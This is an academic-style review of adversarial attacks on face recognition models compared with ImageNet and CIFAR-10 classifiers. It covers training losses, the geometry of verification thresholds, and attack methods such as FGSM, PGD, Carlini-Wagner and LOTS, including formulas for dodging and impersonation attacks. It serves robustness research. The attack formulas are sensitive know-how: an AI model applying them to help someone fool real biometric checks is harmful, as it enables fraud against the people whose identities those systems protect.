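# Adversarial robustness of face recognition models and other specialised image classifiers compared with generic ones

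## How object classifiers and face recognition models work, and how attacks on them are measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. Research on it grew quickly with image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "washer" or "airplane". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a computed change too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier name the wrong category. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

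Most of the early experiments used generic classifiers of this sort, trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Face recognition models specialise in one kind of image, and banks and border agencies use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They are much the same deep convolutional networks as generic classifiers, but they are trained with a different loss and their output is used differently after training. Both differences affect how an attacker proceeds.

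### Scores and embeddings

A classifier has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x)$. The last layer holds one weight vector $W_j$ for each class $j$ (together they form the weight matrix) and computes a score for that class, known as a logit:

$$z_j = W_j^\top f(x) + b_j$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

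$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the class with the highest score wins. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an attacker who wants any wrong answer only has to push one wrong logit above the right one.

Engineers often train a face model in the same way, with people in place of object classes. CASIA-WebFace, a common training set, holds 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, and a network trained on it has a last layer of 10,575 weight vectors. Those vectors are of no use at an airport gate, where hardly anyone passing through was in the training set. After training, engineers therefore throw the class layer away and keep the rest. Deng, Guo and colleagues, in *ArcFace*, keep a network that outputs 512 numbers per face. Rescaling that list to length one gives the embedding, a point on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. To compare two photographs, the system computes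 the squared distance between their embeddings:

$$D(x_1, x_2) = \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings through 2 for a right angle to 4 for opposite points. If it falls below a threshold $\tau$, the system declares a match.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector finds the face and a second step aligns it to standard coordinates before the network processes it. Most laboratory attacks skip these steps and alter the aligned crop directly, which gives the attacker more precise control over the network's input than a camera would.

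An object classifier has no counterpart to the threshold, and much depends on where the operator sets it. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, give the standard definition of the false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as one person:

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs with } D \le \tau}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

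The validation rate, or true accept rate, is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ reduces both this rate and the false accept rate. An operator usually chooses a tolerable false accept rate, such as one in a million, sets $\tau$ to meet it, and then reports the resulting true accept rate.

Robustness studies do not always follow that practice. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a face recognition benchmark, sets each model's threshold to the value that works best on a standard set of test pairs. These thresholds range from 1.083 to 1.683. In angles, one model accepts two photographs as the same person when they are up to about 63 degrees apart, and another accepts them up to about 81 degrees apart.

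Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, and identification means deciding which of many people an image shows. A system is closed-set if everyone it will have to recognise was in the training data, and open-set if the people at test time are new. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how both tasks work in each setting. Closed-set identification is ordinary multi-class classification, and closed-set verification classifies both images and checks whether the labels agree. Open-set verification needs the distance test, and open-set identification repeats that test against every stored photograph and picks the nearest.

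A closed-set face identifier has the same structure as an object classifier, with people as its classes. Any difference in robustness between it and an ImageNet network must therefore come from the images, the number and similarity of the classes, or the training. In an open-set system, the embedding and the threshold could also cause a difference. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes open-set systems as closer to real use.

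### What the training losses ask for

A loss is the number that training drives down. For a generic classifier it is nearly always softmax cross-entropy, which for an image of true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy loss trains a network to raise the probability of the correct class, which is enough when the classes are fixed. In open-set recognition, the largest distance between two photographs of one person should also be smaller than the smallest distance between photographs of two different people, including people who were not in the training data. Cross-entropy does not directly optimise for this.

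The triplet loss of FaceNet goes straight for the distances. It takes an anchor photograph $a$, a second photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else, and computes

$$L = \max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

The triplet loss trains the model to place a photograph of a different person farther from the anchor than the matching photograph is, by at least a margin $\alpha$, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. It needs no class layer. However, most triplets satisfy this condition early in training and contribute nothing, so engineers have to search for triplets that still violate it.

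A later family of losses returned to the class layer and changed its geometry. If both the feature vector and each $W_j$ have length one, the logit reduces to the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between them, and a fixed scale $s$ stretches it to a useful range. Each weight vector then serves as a rough centre for one person's photographs. Angular-margin losses handicap the score of the correct identity during training:

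$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\,\psi(\theta_y)}}{e^{s\,\psi(\theta_y)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The members of the family differ in the function $\psi$.

SphereFace uses $\cos(m\theta)$, which multiplies the angle to make a face lie several times closer to its own centre than to any other. The original version normalised the weights but not the feature vector, whose length therefore takes the place of $s$. CosFace uses $\cos\theta - m$, which requires the cosine for the correct identity to exceed the cosine for any other by a fixed margin. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) and *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented this loss in the same month, the second under the name AM-Softmax. ArcFace uses $\cos(\theta + m)$, which requires a fixed margin in the angle itself, and so in distance along the surface of the sphere.

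For example, if a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own identity's centre and 50 degrees from the nearest rival's, the rival scores $\cos 50° = 0.64$. The correct identity gets the following scores with the margins that worked best in Deng and colleagues' tests.

| Loss | Score of the correct identity | Margin $m$ | Value at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on normalised vectors | $\cos\theta$ | none | 0.77 |
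| SphereFace | $\cos(m\theta)$ | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| CosFace, AM-Softmax | $\cos\theta - m$ | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| ArcFace | $\cos(\theta + m)$ | 0.5 radians (29°) | 0.36 |

Plain softmax already classifies this photograph correctly. Under the other three losses, the correct identity scores below the rival's 0.64, so training keeps pulling the photograph's embedding towards the centre of the correct identity. The margin is applied only during training. Once the class layer is removed, the margin's only remaining effect is on how the embeddings are arranged.

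SphereFace was difficult to train. The cosine of a multiplied angle rises and falls, so the original version needed a piecewise substitute and a schedule that phased the margin in gradually. *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that severe instability limited the method's use and proposes a more stable variant.

Margins improve ordinary accuracy, most of all where the false accept rate must be low. The AM-Softmax paper compares plain softmax with the AM-Softmax loss, using the same 20-layer network and the same training photographs. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an easy benchmark of 6,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 97.1% with softmax to 99.0% with AM-Softmax. On MegaFace, at a false accept rate of one in a million, the share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 50.1% to 84.4%.

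The CosFace paper also makes an early claim about robustness, that with a margin, a small perturbation near the decision boundary is less likely to flip the decision. That argument is about perturbing the embedding, but an attacker perturbs pixels. How far the embedding moves in response depends on the whole network, and none of these losses constrains that directly.

### Measuring the size of a change

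An attack result means little without a statement of how much the attacker was allowed to change. Write the change as $\delta = x' - x$, a list with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel value, but none by more than the limit. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and a limit on it allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm allowed. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers tend to state $\ell_\infty$ budgets in those levels, and 8/255 is a common choice. Carlini and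 Wagner acknowledge that no such norm is a perfect measure of what people notice.

Image size complicates comparisons between models. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels has 37,632 values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If an attacker shifts every value by 8 levels, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change is the same for both, but with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the $\ell_2$ norm is about 6.1 for the face and 1.7 for the CIFAR-10 image. The RobFR benchmark therefore divides $\ell_2$ distances by the square root of the number of values.

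In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $w$. Shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon w n$, so the change grows with $n$ even if $\epsilon$ stays the same. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. If they are right, a model with larger input images may look more fragile under the same $\ell_\infty$ budget because of its input size, regardless of whether it classifies faces or objects.

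### Attacks on a classifier

The attacks below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss $J(x, y)$ with respect to the image. This gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack adjusts the image while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of full size:

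$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes little compute but is crude, because it takes the step that would be optimal if the loss were linear in the pixels over the whole distance $\epsilon$. Even so, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of a small neural network to 89.4%, with a large budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

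The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that it stays within the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. BIM used steps of one pixel level and took ten steps for a budget of 8. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest budgets, then lowered it little further until the budget reached 32 levels. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48.

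Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues use it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is nearly the same procedure. The practical difference, which *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also notes, is that PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, so an attacker can restart it several times and keep the best result. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

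Momentum BIM, which its inventors call MI-FGSM and the face literature calls MIM, keeps a running average of past gradients and steps along that:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

With $\mu = 0$, the momentum method reduces to BIM. It is designed for transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples computed on a model the attacker has also fool other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed examples on Inception v3 and tested them on a related network, Inception v4. Both methods fooled Inception v3 every time, but BIM fooled Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the momentum method.

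The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest change that works, and so has no fixed budget. In the version where any wrong class will do, it minimises

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the correct class has the highest score and reaches zero as soon as a wrong class matches that score, which leaves the optimiser with only the size of the change to reduce. The constant $c$, chosen by search, balances the two terms. The attack is slow, typically needing far more gradient steps than BIM, but it usually finds smaller perturbations.

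All of these attacks have a targeted form, in which the attacker chooses one wrong class and moves the input towards it. The distinction matters on ImageNet because, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, an untargeted attack may do no more than change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. An untargeted attack is easier against a model with many near-identical classes than against one with ten very different classes.

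### The one change a face model needs

A deployed face model has no logits and no list of classes, so $J(x, y)$ does not exist. The attacker replaces it with the distance between two embeddings: that of the image under attack and that of a reference photograph $x^r$, typically the one the system has on file. The update rules carry over otherwise unchanged. Yang and colleagues write out the whole set this way, and the two goals differ only in direction:

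$$\text{dodging:}\quad \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} D(x', x^r) \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation:}\quad \min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} D(x', x^r)$$

In dodging, $x$ and $x^r$ show the same person, and the attack succeeds when their distance rises above $\tau$. Someone evading surveillance would want this. In impersonation they show different people, and the attack succeeds when the distance falls below $\tau$, as someone unlocking another person's account would want. FGSM for dodging, for example, becomes

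$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^r)\big)$$

and impersonation puts a minus sign in front of $\epsilon$. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the term that compared logits becomes $\max(\tau - D(x', x^r),\, 0)$ for dodging.

Dodging loosely resembles an untargeted attack on a classifier, and impersonation a targeted one. However, a dodging face only has to leave the region around its own reference photograph and need not look like anyone else. The threshold also matters in a way that has no equivalent for classifiers. An operator who lowers $\tau$ to reduce false accepts makes impersonation harder and dodging easier without changing the network's weights. Two face models tested at different false accept rates can therefore differ in measured robustness even if their embeddings respond to pixel changes in the same way.

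### Three measures, and the trouble with weak attacks

Studies report robustness in three main ways.

The success rate at a fixed budget is the share of test images, or pairs, on which the attack works within $\epsilon$. It is easy to interpret, but it saturates near 100%. The BIM attacks run by Dong and colleagues succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time against four normally trained ImageNet networks, so their success rates can't be used to rank those networks.

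To measure the median minimum perturbation, the experimenter searches for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack works on each image and reports the median over the test set. A higher median means a more robust model. This measure can separate two models that both fail completely at an $\epsilon$ of 8 levels, but it doesn't describe the tails of the distribution.

Accuracy under attack, often called robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the model still gets right after the attack. It also counts the mistakes the model makes without an attack, so a classifier that is right on 80% of clean images, and wrong on half of those after the attack, has a robust accuracy of 40%. Many papers on classifiers compute an attack's success rate only over images that the model got right before the attack. Yang and colleagues count all test pairs, so their success rate and accuracy under attack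 add up to 100%. This choice hardly matters for a face model that is right on 99% of clean pairs, but it does matter for models that have undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), since these tend to lose clean accuracy.

All three measures are limited by the attack used. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one does not prove that there are none, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their own attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

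Face models show the same effect, and the choice of attack can change their ranking as well as their measured robustness. In the dodging tests of Yang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 network had a median minimum perturbation of 1.53 under FGSM (in pixel levels, normalised $\ell_2$), compared with 1.33 for a different network trained with the CosFace loss. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 0.79 and 0.85. FGSM roughly doubled the apparent robustness of the first model and put the two in the wrong order. A study that relies on FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of which model is more robust.

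By 2020, poorly configured attacks were a serious problem in tests of object classifiers. Researchers generally ran PGD on their own defences and chose the step size, number of steps and loss themselves, and a poor choice could make a defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for minimum perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are uninformative. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack because some classifiers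 defeat one or another of them almost completely. In the paper's tests, at least one of the four always worked well. AutoAttack became the standard test behind RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

AutoAttack does not apply directly to open-set face recognition, because its cross-entropy and logit-difference losses and its FAB attack all work on class scores, which an embedding model does not output. Face studies have mostly used adapted versions of BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, with each group choosing its own settings, roughly as in object classification before AutoAttack. Robustness figures for face models are therefore more likely to be too high.

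### The question in two parts

Testing whether face recognition models share the weakness of object classifiers is comparatively easy. It requires a competent white-box attack on a range of face models, limited to image changes too small for a person to notice.

Determining whether a specialised model is more or less fragile than a generic one is much harder, because a face model and an ImageNet classifier usually differ in several respects: training images, input size, architecture, loss, and what counts as a successful attack. A fair test would change one of these, hold the others fixed, and use the same strong attack on both models. Few studies do this. Most control one or two of the differences, and how much we can learn about specialisation from their results depends on which ones they control.

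## What theory predicts about embeddings and margins

Discarding the class layer leaves an attacker without logits to work on, but it gives no protection. A gradient attack needs only a number that varies smoothly with the pixels and settles the outcome, and the distance between two embeddings is such a number. Embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between a photograph $x$ and the reference $x^r$ is

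$$D(x, x^r) = 2 - 2\,f(x^r)^\top f(x)$$

The product on the right has the same form as a logit, $W_j^\top f(x)$, but the embedding of the reference photograph replaces a class's weight vector. A verification system is in effect a classifier with a single class, and it still uses all the layers that turn pixels into features.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. If $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding number with respect to every pixel value, then

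$$\nabla_x D(x, x^r) = 2\,J(x)^\top\big(f(x) - f(x^r)\big)$$

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent formula for the unsquared distance. Deep metric learning is the general term for training networks to place similar inputs close together.

The exception is when $x$ and $x^r$ are the same image, because the bracket and the gradient are then zero. FGSM and BIM would leave the image unchanged, which could be mistaken for perfect robustness. This problem arises in *FaceQAN* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2022), which attacks each photograph against its own embedding and uses the difficulty of the attack as a measure of image quality. The method first adds a little random noise to the photograph, and repeats this with several independent noise patterns because each one starts the attack in an arbitrary direction. The random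 start in PGD has the same effect. Someone attacking a real system rarely meets the problem, since the photograph on file is normally a different one.

### How large a change is enough

For a small change $\delta$, the distance changes by approximately $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of $D$. To this approximation, the FGSM step produces the largest change possible within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, which is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general version for a classifier's loss. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient replaces the $\ell_1$ norm.

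The attack succeeds once the change in distance covers the gap to the threshold $\tau$, so the smallest sufficient budget is roughly

$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{\lvert \tau - D(x, x^r)\rvert}{\lVert \nabla_x D(x, x^r)\rVert_1}$$

The 50-layer ArcFace network that Yang and colleagues tested has a threshold of 1.445. Solving $2 - 2\cos\theta = 1.445$ gives $\cos\theta = 0.2775$, an angle of about 74 degrees. The embeddings of two unrelated faces should be about 90 degrees apart, because random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. A trained network need not spread its embeddings at random, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar pattern for object classes. In an ImageNet network, the angles between the features and the weight vectors of the wrong classes average 90.01 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.02.

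At 90 degrees the squared distance is 2, so an impersonator has to close a gap of 0.555. Suppose the attacker may change each of the 37,632 input values by 1.25 levels, the median that Yang and colleagues measured for BIM impersonation of this network. The average sensitivity that suffices is then

$$\frac{0.555}{37{,}632 \times 1.25} \approx 0.000012 \text{ per level}$$

on a scale that runs from 0 to 4. No single pixel matters much. The attack works because tens of thousands of tiny effects all push the same way. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out. If all the sensitivities were equal in size, it would typically move the distance by about 0.003, some 194 times less.

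The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the original image and the altered one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this assumption on small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in several ways. With a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 levels, the average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, however it was trained. This budget is about the size of the change in the example, but they did not test embeddings.

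### Impersonation, dodging and the threshold

To compare the two attacks, we also need the typical angle between two photographs of the same person. In an ArcFace network that Deng and colleagues trained on CASIA-WebFace, photographs from LFW lay on average 28 degrees from the mean embedding of the person shown. Two photographs that deviate from the mean in unrelated directions would be about 39 degrees apart. The table uses 39 degrees for dodging and 90 degrees for impersonation, at the lowest and highest thresholds in Yang and colleagues' benchmark and at the threshold from the example.

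| Threshold $\tau$ | As an angle | Turn needed to impersonate | Turn needed to dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | 63° | 27° | 24° |
| 1.445 | 74° | 16° | 35° |
| 1.683 | 81° | 9° | 42° |

When an operator tightens the threshold by one degree, an impersonator must turn the embedding one degree further and a dodger one degree less. The two must turn it equally far when the threshold is about 64 degrees, a squared distance of 1.14. At larger angles, where the threshold is looser, impersonation should need the smaller change to the image, provided that the embedding turns equally easily in both cases.

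Angles are more reliable than squared distances here. As the angle grows, the squared distance changes at a rate of $2\sin\theta$, which is nearly constant between 74 and 90 degrees but much lower at 39 degrees. The gap-over-gradient estimate is therefore accurate for impersonation but overstates the change needed for dodging, by about 30% in the example.

In Yang and colleagues' BIM tests with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of 15 models, although they describe it as the harder attack. The geometry explains most of this, since most of their thresholds are well above 1.14. The exception, FaceNet, has a threshold of 1.159, close to the balance point. But the geometry can't be the whole explanation, because impersonation was also easier than dodging on the AM-Softmax model, which has the lowest threshold. Unrelated faces may be less than 90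 degrees apart in that model, or its embedding may turn more easily towards another face than away from its own.

The predicted difference is also too large. For the ArcFace network in the example, the table suggests that dodging should take 2.2 times as much change as impersonation, but the measured ratio was 1.4. This may be because a dodger can turn the embedding in whichever direction it moves most easily, while an impersonator has to turn it towards one particular face.

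Against an ordinary classifier, an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever wrong class is cheapest to reach:

$$\epsilon^* \approx \min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_j)(x)\rVert_1}$$

On ImageNet the minimum is taken over 999 wrong classes, whereas verification has only one boundary, which ought to make the face model more robust. That advantage disappears when a system searches a whole gallery of stored faces and the impersonator will accept a match with any of them. Deng and colleagues found that, for the average person in LFW, the nearest other person's mean embedding was 67 degrees away. It would be about 81 degrees away if the same number of embeddings pointed in random directions. The 67-degree figure is also inside the example's 74-degree threshold (which comes from a different network), so an attacker free to choose a victim might barely need to alter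 the image.

Attackers also gain if they can alter both photographs. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that this is possible when a system groups unlabelled images by similarity, because it has no fixed stored embedding to compare against. If the two images are equally sensitive, the first-order estimate is that each needs half as much change as when only one is altered.

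### What a margin changes

Deng and colleagues write the SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace margins as one expression for the score of the correct identity, $\cos(m_1\theta + m_2) - m_3$. The loss depends on the image only through the angles between its embedding and the weight vectors of the training identities, and does not include the derivative of the embedding with respect to the pixels. Two networks with the same weight vectors that produce the same embedding for each training photograph therefore have exactly the same loss, even if tiny changes to those photographs move one network's embeddings much further than the other's.

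This is still true of current face models. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that margin-based softmax losses dominate the best results. Newer variants such as *ExpFace* (2025), which applies an exponential margin to the angle, also use only angles.

In the estimate, a margin improves robustness only if it widens the gap in the numerator by a larger factor than it raises the gradient. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from object classification. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 scored the correct class 10.2 above the runner-up, yet that lead vanished within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. The paper compares the ResNet with a network whose Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input, is fixed at 1. This network's certified radius, the distance within which no change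 can flip the answer, was about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's lead vanished. That radius corresponds to a lead of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

Part of the ResNet's lead may come from scale. Doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles both the gap and the gradient, so robustness doesn't change. A face model can't inflate its gap this way because every embedding has length one. Its angles are therefore more meaningful than raw logit margins, but they measure only the gap, and robustness depends on the ratio of the gap to the gradient.

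Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with plain softmax on normalised vectors, using the same ResNet-50 and training set. Their angle statistics show how far a margin widens the gap.

| Average angle | Softmax | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Training people: photograph to own mean | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| Training people: mean to nearest other mean | 59.2° | 65.8° |
| New people (LFW): photograph to own mean | 34.0° | 28.1° |
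| New people (LFW): mean to nearest other mean | 65.6° | 66.6° |

For people who were not in the training data, the margin still pulls photographs of the same person together, about half as much as in training, but it barely pushes different people apart. Dodging depends on how close one person's photographs are to each other, and impersonation depends on how far apart different people are, so a margin should help more against dodging.

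The theory does not settle how a margin affects the gradient, so experimenters have to measure it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* presents a trade-off in which scores that respond less to changes in the features are more robust but may separate the classes less well. A loss that demands more separation could therefore also raise sensitivity. But the gradient does not have to be as steep as it is. Photographs of two different people usually differ by tens of levels at many pixels, so a much smoother function could still tell them apart.

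Engineers could instead limit the slope directly. *LipSim* (2023), which concerns networks that measure how similar two images look, proves that if the map from image to unit-length embedding has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the distance from the embedding to a fixed reference. In the impersonation example, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.28 could then succeed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 37,632 values, a change of that size would alter each value by about a third of a level. To guarantee robustness to changes of 8 levels per value, the constant would have to be below about 0.05.

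### Why robust training is harder with a metric loss

Adversarial training is straightforward with cross-entropy because the loss for one image depends only on that image, its label and the weights. The triplet loss depends on three images. An attack on the anchor $a$ can both raise $D(a,p)$ and lower $D(a,n)$, while an attack on the matching photograph $p$ or the non-matching photograph $n$ affects only one distance. The worst change to a photograph in one triplet may be harmless in another.

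Panum and colleagues consider three ways to set up the problem. The most direct is to find the worst changes to all the training images jointly, but attacking the whole dataset at every step is impractical and does not fit the sampling methods that metric losses rely on. The second attacks each pair or triplet separately and alters only one image in it. The third keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on how far an attack can move an image's embedding from its original position.

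In their experiments they alter only the matching photograph, because attacking the non-matching one could bring it very close to the anchor, which can make training unstable. Restricting the attack in this way makes training feasible but leaves out attacks that alter several images together. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which adds a triplet loss to the adversarial training of a classifier, also alters one image per triplet. It simplifies further by computing the attack from the classification loss alone, because including the triplet term would be too slow.

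Ke writes out the full problem, with all three images under attack, and also warns that a moving target can keep training from converging. The target in metric learning is itself an embedding, so it changes whenever the network's weights change, whereas a classifier's label stays fixed.

Angular-margin losses avoid most of this. Each photograph's loss depends only on its own embedding and the class weight vectors, so PGD can attack each photograph separately, as with an object classifier. The weight vectors change during training, but they do not depend on which other photographs are in the batch. However, the training attack pushes a face away from its class's weight vector, while an attacker on the deployed system works against a single reference photograph.

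### Predictions for experiments

If the fragility lies in the shared layers, a network's logits and its embedding distances should both be vulnerable to small input changes. Any difference in their vulnerability should come from how far and in which direction the features have to move. An experimenter can test this without training a second network.

Changing only the loss should have a moderate effect. With the threshold held at 74 degrees, the tighter clusters that Deng and colleagues measured on LFW increase the angle by which a dodging attack must rotate the embedding from about 27 to 35 degrees, or by 28%. If face models with the same backbone differ several-fold in robustness, their gradients must differ too.

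Vulnerability should depend on image size, whatever the images show. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, because networks with more inputs start out with smaller weights. They proved this for untrained networks without residual connections, and it also held after ordinary training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side. An ImageNet network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels has four times as many inputs as a face model at 112 by 112, so it should take about half the change per pixel to be fooled. A CIFAR-10 network should tolerate about 3.5 times as much change per pixel as the face model. A face model could therefore look more robust than an ImageNet classifier and less robust than a CIFAR-10 one because of image size alone.

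Adversarial training should help more than any margin, because it acts on the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on a mix of clean images and images with small adversarial changes is, to a first approximation, the same as penalising the gradient's norm. They also found that gradients remained much larger on test images than on training images. This may affect open-set face recognition more than object classification, because its test photographs also show people who were not in the training data.

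## Experiments that compare a classifier's output with its embedding

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, ran an early direct test of whether a network's class scores and its embedding are equally easy to attack. They first ran VGG Face, a public face recognition network, as a classifier with a softmax output over the 2,622 people in its training data. They then removed the class layer and built two systems on the embedding, one using Euclidean distance and the other cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings). All three systems share images, input size, training and weights below the output, so none of these can explain a difference in robustness.

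The distance systems compare each face with a template. Rozsa and colleagues made a template for each of the 2,622 people by averaging the embeddings of up to 50 test photographs. They compared the remaining test photographs with every template, which gave 130,233 same-person comparisons and about 341 million different-person ones, and set both thresholds at a false accept rate of 0.001. The cosine threshold was 0.1544, an angle of about 32 degrees. Angles from differently trained networks are not comparable, so this does not show that the system is stricter than those in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where the thresholds were 63 to 81 degrees. The false accept rate is a better guide to strictness.

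Each experiment used twelve photographs of actors, six of people in the training data and six of people outside it. It tried to make each photograph pass for every other person in the data, for a total of 31,458 attempts.

### How the attack copies another face's features

The attack, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), pulls the network's internal features for one image towards a chosen target $t$. It uses the gradient of half the squared distance between them:

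$$g = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t - f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ can be the output of any layer, and the features are not rescaled to length one. The iterative version repeats these steps:

1. Compute $g$ at the current image.
2. Divide $g$ by its largest absolute entry. The most sensitive pixel value will then move by one level and the others by a fraction of a level.
3. Subtract the result from the image and clip every value to the range from 0 to 255.
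4. Round a copy of the image to whole pixel levels and check whether the system under attack accepts the copy as the target person.
5. If it does not, return to the first step with the unrounded image, and give up after 500 steps.

Continuing from the unrounded image preserves steps smaller than half an intensity level, which rounding would erase. LOTS keeps the gradient's proportions, so most of the change goes to the pixels that affect the features most, whereas BIM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount.

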